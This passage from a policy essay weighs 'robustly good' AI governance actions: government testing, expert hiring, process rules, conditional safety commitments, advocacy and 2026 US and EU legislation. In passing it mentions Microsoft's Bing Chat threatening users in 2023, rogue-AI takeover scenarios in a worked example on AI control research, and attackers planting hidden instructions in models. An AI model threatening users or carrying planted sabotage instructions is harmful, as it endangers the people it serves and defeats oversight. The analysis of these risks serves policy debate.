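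Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the center would move to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had asked officials at the center to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. Closer ties could help if warnings reach someone with the power to act, but they could do harm if the White House doesn't want the warnings or wants to use test results against companies it dislikes.

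Evaluation helps in most futures if testers have good access and can publish what they find. A weak testing program may be worse than none if it leads officials to believe that someone is already watching for danger.

### Expertise in government

Marsh thought only a handful of people in the US government understood in 2025 where AI was heading. One of the few policies Marsh supported without reservation was a joint select committee of Congress on AGI. It would bring together the best-informed members of both houses for about two years, with specialist staff and the power to subpoena AI companies, including for confidential information. The existing committees are overburdened, and AGI is relevant to nearly all of their work. Marsh also liked that Congress contains many viewpoints, which is useful if one danger is a small group using AI to take power.

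Such a committee could take up disputes like the one over METR's evidence. Byrne has had to ask Anthropic for the report by letter. In the United States, Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena the company.

Marsh also wanted the executive branch to hire specialists, especially in the White House and the Commerce Department. The government could create a reserve corps, appoint consultants, or borrow people from universities and nonprofits. But it pays much less than AI companies do. It may also insist on political loyalty, or put specialists under managers who know little about AI. Marsh warned that some self-described experts on AI strategy mainly want power, and that others want superintelligence whether or not it is aligned.

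One solution to the pay problem is to borrow staff whose own organizations cover most of their salaries, but this can create a political problem. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics complained that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention to speculative risks and promoting rules that could favor the leading AI companies. Even if the fellows gave good advice, suspicion about who paid them could make officials less willing to take it.

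Experts can also have divided loyalties when they move from government to industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to Britain's prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In her September letter, Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

Marsh recognized that more government expertise could do net harm by making bad regulation more likely or by helping the executive branch take control of the AI industry. Marsh considered this a minor risk because the United States is fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. Someone who worries more about presidents than about chief executives should give expert staff a negative score in at least one future.

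CAISSI's troubles suggest that a more common failure is losing expertise when people leave or priorities change. This limits the benefit of hiring, but it also makes mistakes easier to correct, because a government can usually replace a bad adviser more easily than it can repeal a bad law. Hiring is therefore a stronger candidate for a robustly good action than level-5 security or testing without access.

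### Why agreement among experts is weak evidence

A government could also ask experts which actions are robustly good. Rethink Priorities did something similar in its 2022 survey about funding intermediate goals. It also asked respondents for their overall plan for managing transformative AI, when they expected it to arrive, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Its public post describes the questions but not the answers, which are in a linked folder with rules about sharing them.

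Even if a large majority of respondents supported one of the goals, that would be weak evidence that the goal is robust. The think tank chose people it believed knew about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the distant future. Many of them had probably read the same work, so the 107 answers are not independent. More than half of those invited did not reply, and they may have held different views.

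The question was also about funding, not about how each goal would perform in different futures. A respondent could support a goal that does great good in one future and harm in several others, as licensing does in the invented example. Two respondents could both support "better information security" while one means level 3 and the other level 5. Experts can also share a blind spot. For example, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz.

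### Considerations nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has a more fundamental objection. People who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future, have to allow for effects they have not thought of. DiGiovanni argues that there is no principled way to do this, and that whether an action is judged good depends on an arbitrary choice.

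Suppose the known effects of an action are worth +10, and the effects nobody has thought of could be worth anything from −50 to +50. The total then lies between −40 and +60. It is +10 if we guess that the unknown effects average out to zero, and −10 if we guess that they average −20. If nothing supports the first guess over the second, nothing supports calling the action good. On DiGiovanni's view, one action is better than another only if it does better under every reasonable set of guesses.

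The argument's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Suppose the research makes a permanent takeover by rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and lasting control by well-meaning humans 1 point more likely. If the takeover is worth 0.7 on some scale and the human future is worth 2, the research is worth about +0.006 once the remaining outcomes are included. If the human future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people settle on bad values too early, the research is worth about −0.012. Many people would reject the 0.2 figure, but the argument is that nobody understands the very long run well enough to rule it out.

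One critic replied that a correct probability may exist even if we do not know how to arrive at it. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence does not favor one precise figure over another, even after allowing for intuitions that are hard to put into words.

Early advocacy about AI risk is the disputed historical example. People who warned about advanced AI wanted to make it safer, but their warnings may have encouraged others to build it. If they once thought their work was clearly good and later learned of an effect that reversed that judgment, today's judgments could be just as fragile. Another critic doubts that this happened, because Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" for this kind of danger by 2011, and some people were already criticizing AI safety work on these grounds in 2015. The advocates may have misjudged a risk they knew about. The response is that they knew of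 it only in outline, and gave it too little weight because they could not see how the harm would happen.

The objection is much stronger for the distant future than for the next few years. A government does not need to predict the distant future to learn whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But Karnofsky and Muehlhauser care about the very long run, so they cannot set the objection aside as easily.

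The most natural reply is that building capacity is an exception. Trained staff and good testing programs would let people respond to considerations nobody has thought of yet, so the possibility of such considerations should count in favor of building capacity. DiGiovanni answers that any real program also has side effects, which could influence events that fix the course of the future for a very long time. If these side effects outweigh the benefit of being able to correct mistakes, capacity-building is no more robust than any other action. DiGiovanni helped judge a contest for responses to the argument, in which one entry proposed building capacity in ways that have small side effects. DiGiovanni was not yet convinced that even this was better than doing nothing.

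## Does the rule favor inaction or neglect high-value bets?

Critics say that preferring robustly good actions gives governments an excuse to do nothing until a danger is obvious. Critics also say it steers money toward modest, harmless projects and away from risky ones that could achieve much more. These objections need separate answers, because a funder can fund many projects and still pass over the best bets.

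### Waiting for proof

The charge that the rule favors inaction draws on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that both industries delayed regulation by insisting on more evidence. They quote similar objections from three debates. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 members of Congress objected that current evidence did not support the precautions in SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor then vetoed.

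AI companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. A government that waits for evidence before acting may depend on the companies it would regulate to disclose it.

The history is selective, since tobacco and fossil fuels both turned out to be dangerous. A fairer test would include early alarms that proved false. The robustness rule also allows people to act on a suspicion without proof, as long as the action would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong. But in 2023 Karnofsky advised governments to hold off on specific regulations, so the charge applies more to his use of the rule than to the rule itself.

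### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose a way to avoid inaction that depends on the type of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while a process rule limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Ignorance about AI risks can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt labels and record-keeping sooner, because they supply the missing information.

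The paper lists 15 objectives of this sort. Governments could require developers to:

- register frontier models, including those they never release;
- let an independent party assess a model's risks and report the findings;
- document their computing power, security measures and shutdown procedures;
- report serious incidents promptly.

Governments could also protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. Without such rules, companies have a reason to keep quiet about dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about one can be used against the company in a lawsuit. If the law requires companies to record dangers and outsiders can read the records, companies have a reason to fix the problems instead.

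In February 2025 Casper and colleagues judged that the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 objectives and that the United States had met only one, because it had a government AI institute. American states have since filled some of the gap. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

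In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock reach a similar position by focusing on government capacity. They want governments to set up reporting channels, testing programs and definitions that officials can update quickly, and to regulate more heavily only if the need becomes clear. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible.

Karnofsky objects that governments rarely undo rules. A threshold based on computing power may cover the wrong models within a few years and stay in force anyway. This matters more for licensing than for reporting requirements, because an outdated licensing rule can keep a useful product off the market, while an outdated reporting rule creates needless paperwork.

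The answer also depends on the rule's legal form. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares several frameworks. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend, but it lets officials change some provisions and leaves many details to standards and a code of practice. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which included reporting requirements, after about fifteen months. In that case, a rule that produced evidence was too easy to revoke.

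Process rules therefore look like strong candidates for robustly good actions, though someone in government has to read the reports and use them fairly.

### What a delay costs

The invented example of licensing and expert staff can show when waiting makes sense. Suppose the government hires staff first and licenses frontier models only if the staff find that dangerous AI is coming. Assume for now that the staff always spot the danger and never raise a false alarm. Let *f* be the share of licensing's 100-point benefit that remains after the delay.

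The government then scores 10 + 100*f* in the dangerous future and 10 in each of the other two. If the three futures are equally likely, waiting scores 10 + 33.3*f* on average, while licensing at once, without hiring staff, scores 13.3. Waiting is therefore better if more than a tenth of the benefit survives. If half survives, waiting scores 26.7.

This comparison is biased toward waiting, because only the government that waits gets any staff. A government that did both at once would score 110, −30 and −10, for an average of 23.3. Waiting scores higher only if more than 40% of the benefit survives.

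Missed warnings and fast progress both make waiting worse. If the staff spot the danger with probability *d*, waiting is worth 10 + 33.3*df*.

| Benefit that survives the delay | Chance of spotting the danger | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 26.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 18.3 |
| 20% | 100% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 40% | 12.7 |

Waiting beats doing both at once only in the top row, and in the bottom row it does worse than even licensing alone. Higher stakes also favor acting early. If licensing scored +1,000 in the dangerous future, about 94% of the benefit would have to survive for waiting to beat doing both.

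Kolt and colleagues give a reason to expect a low *f*. Closing borders early in a pandemic can stop a disease from spreading, but closing them later, with better information, may achieve little. They think the same could be true of AI systems that spread quickly and fail in connected ways.

Legislation adds to the delay. The EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. In the United States, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. A government that plans to act when danger appears has to allow for this time, which is a good argument for passing emergency powers before it needs them.

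### Promises with a trigger

Conditional commitments are meant to shorten the delay by settling the response in advance. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR on a version for AI companies. A company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it will have in place if a model acquires it. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would make sure that users could not easily bypass the model's safeguards. Most leading developers now have such a policy.

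In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky gave the policies a mixed review. He said they had made companies work harder on safety. For instance, Anthropic's security team said it needed more people to meet the new policy, and got them. He also said lawmakers had borrowed heavily from the policies.

But many people took the policies as promises to stop development if the safeguards weren't ready. Under METR's original design, a company could continue if competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided it was open about doing so. Karnofsky thought some companies had made promises they would not keep, and that outsiders then treated sensible revisions as betrayals. He now wants ambitious but achievable targets and would drop commitments to pause unilaterally, which would also suit his employer, Anthropic.

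The escape clause makes these commitments weakest during a race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Karnofsky would address this with regulation that covers every company, using the voluntary policies as a prototype.

A commitment also needs a trigger that comes early enough. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large speed-up. In its amended S-1 securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. A trigger that responds to forecasts can bring in safeguards before the danger arrives, but it leaves more to the company's judgment, since outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast.

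Early triggers will produce more false alarms, but these may be worth accepting. Suppose that half of licensing's benefit survives the delay and that the staff wrongly call for licensing 20% of the time in each of the two safer futures. The value of waiting then falls from 26.7 to 22.7, slightly below the value of doing both at once. If the earlier trigger preserved 80% of the benefit instead of half, with the same rate of false alarms, the value would rise to 32.7. These figures include the full harm of each mistaken licensing requirement, as if the government never repealed it.

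### Ideas without champions

The second charge is about what funders support. *An Activist View of AI Governance* argues that the field spends too much on research and too little on advocacy. The series appeared in 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can. Its author ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and the first post was partly a fundraiser for the group.

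The series estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. It calls this ratio backwards, because the main problem is that AI companies profit from taking risks with other people's safety, and changing that takes political effort. It gives eleven examples of good but unused ideas. One is an antitrust waiver that would let rival developers agree on safety standards, which is similar to an idea on Muehlhauser's 2023 list. Legal researchers had proposed a waiver in 2021, but the author knew of nobody who had drafted one for the Justice Department to sign. Another is an international hotline for AI emergencies, which still lacked a detailed plan.

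The author thinks the case for acting is overwhelming. The Center for AI Policy's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. A 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths would be worth $1 trillion, even if each life were valued at only $1 million. Waiting would not avoid opposition, since Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon already employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024.

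The trillion-dollar figure leaves out uncertainty about whether the rules would do more good than harm. If the same rules also had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that large, perhaps by giving the lead to a more reckless developer, the two effects would cancel out. The author answers that companies are very unlikely to move abroad and that an audit costs little compared with training a frontier model. The disagreement is therefore about how likely the rules are to backfire.

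*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, another post on the forum, accepts more of the case for caution. Failed research usually just wastes effort, while failed advocacy can make AI a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. But the post argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI could arrive within five years will have to take some of those risks.

Muehlhauser responded to similar complaints in late 2024. He said his team was uncertain how large the risks were, which mattered most, when they might arrive and what would reduce them, so most of its funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. But he said organizations it supported regularly pushed for rules that nearly all frontier AI companies seemed to oppose. He also credited most concrete progress to people who had worked quietly for years on things like government AI safety institutes, export controls and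 company safety policies.

This is a good answer to the claim that his team avoided controversy, but it doesn't show that the balance was right. Muehlhauser himself thought the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will, which is the advocates' main point. One critic replied that the quiet work had probably done more harm than good, because export controls had fed a race with China and company policies had delayed regulation. If that is even plausible, working behind the scenes is also a bet that could do net harm.

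The robustness rule may not be the main reason advocacy lacks money. When Open Philanthropy declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, it doubted the group's political skills and lobbying record, but it praised the group's policy ideas and did not say they might do harm. It also said that donations to lobbying groups were scarce, partly because such donations get less favorable tax treatment.

### Small steps and international agreements

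Some goals bring little benefit until almost everyone takes part. Karnofsky gave the example of ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make theft impossible, a hostile state can still steal from one of the other seven, so there is hardly any benefit until all ten are secure. Preventing sabotage is useful even if only some companies manage it, because if attackers have planted hidden instructions in seven companies' models, the world can still rely on the other three.

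An international agreement to slow AI may achieve little if one major power stays out. A government could hire experts, fund safety research and improve its tests, and each of these steps could be robustly good without making a rival more likely to sign. This is the best argument for spending some money on ambitious campaigns that will probably fail.

Karnofsky accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the only way to be highly confident of safety is to end the race and have everyone follow the same rules, and he hopes the people campaigning for a strict international system succeed. He also thinks modest measures can help them by working out how the rules would operate and by revealing dangers that change people's minds. The AI Futures Project's pause scenario supports him on the need to work out the rules, because the technology to verify a pause is missing. But Karnofsky also believes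 many AI developers want to race and would not slow down even if others did. If so, better information about the dangers may not persuade them.

### The 2023 bets in late 2026

Several of Muehlhauser's bets now have supporters in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of which was law as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

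| Muehlhauser's idea, 2023 | Closest proposal, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| License frontier models | The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release |
| Test models for safety | All three would set up evaluations, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies |
| Clarify liability for harms | The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
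| Create a way to stop dangerous training quickly | The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The bills differ in how much they favor waiting. The MONITOR Act is close to immediate licensing, although Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is closer to building expertise first and intervening if a model proves dangerous. Without waiting for Congress, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

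Europe has gone further in law. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

It is hard to say whether more advocacy would have brought such laws sooner. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support a broad federal AI bill. That fits Karnofsky's guess in 2025 that any game changer would probably not be something a person said or wrote. But lawmakers alarmed by a new model still need a workable bill, and the advocates complained that too few people were writing them.

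Reps. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). More than four months later, Congress had not passed it. The SAFE AI Act would take even longer because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.
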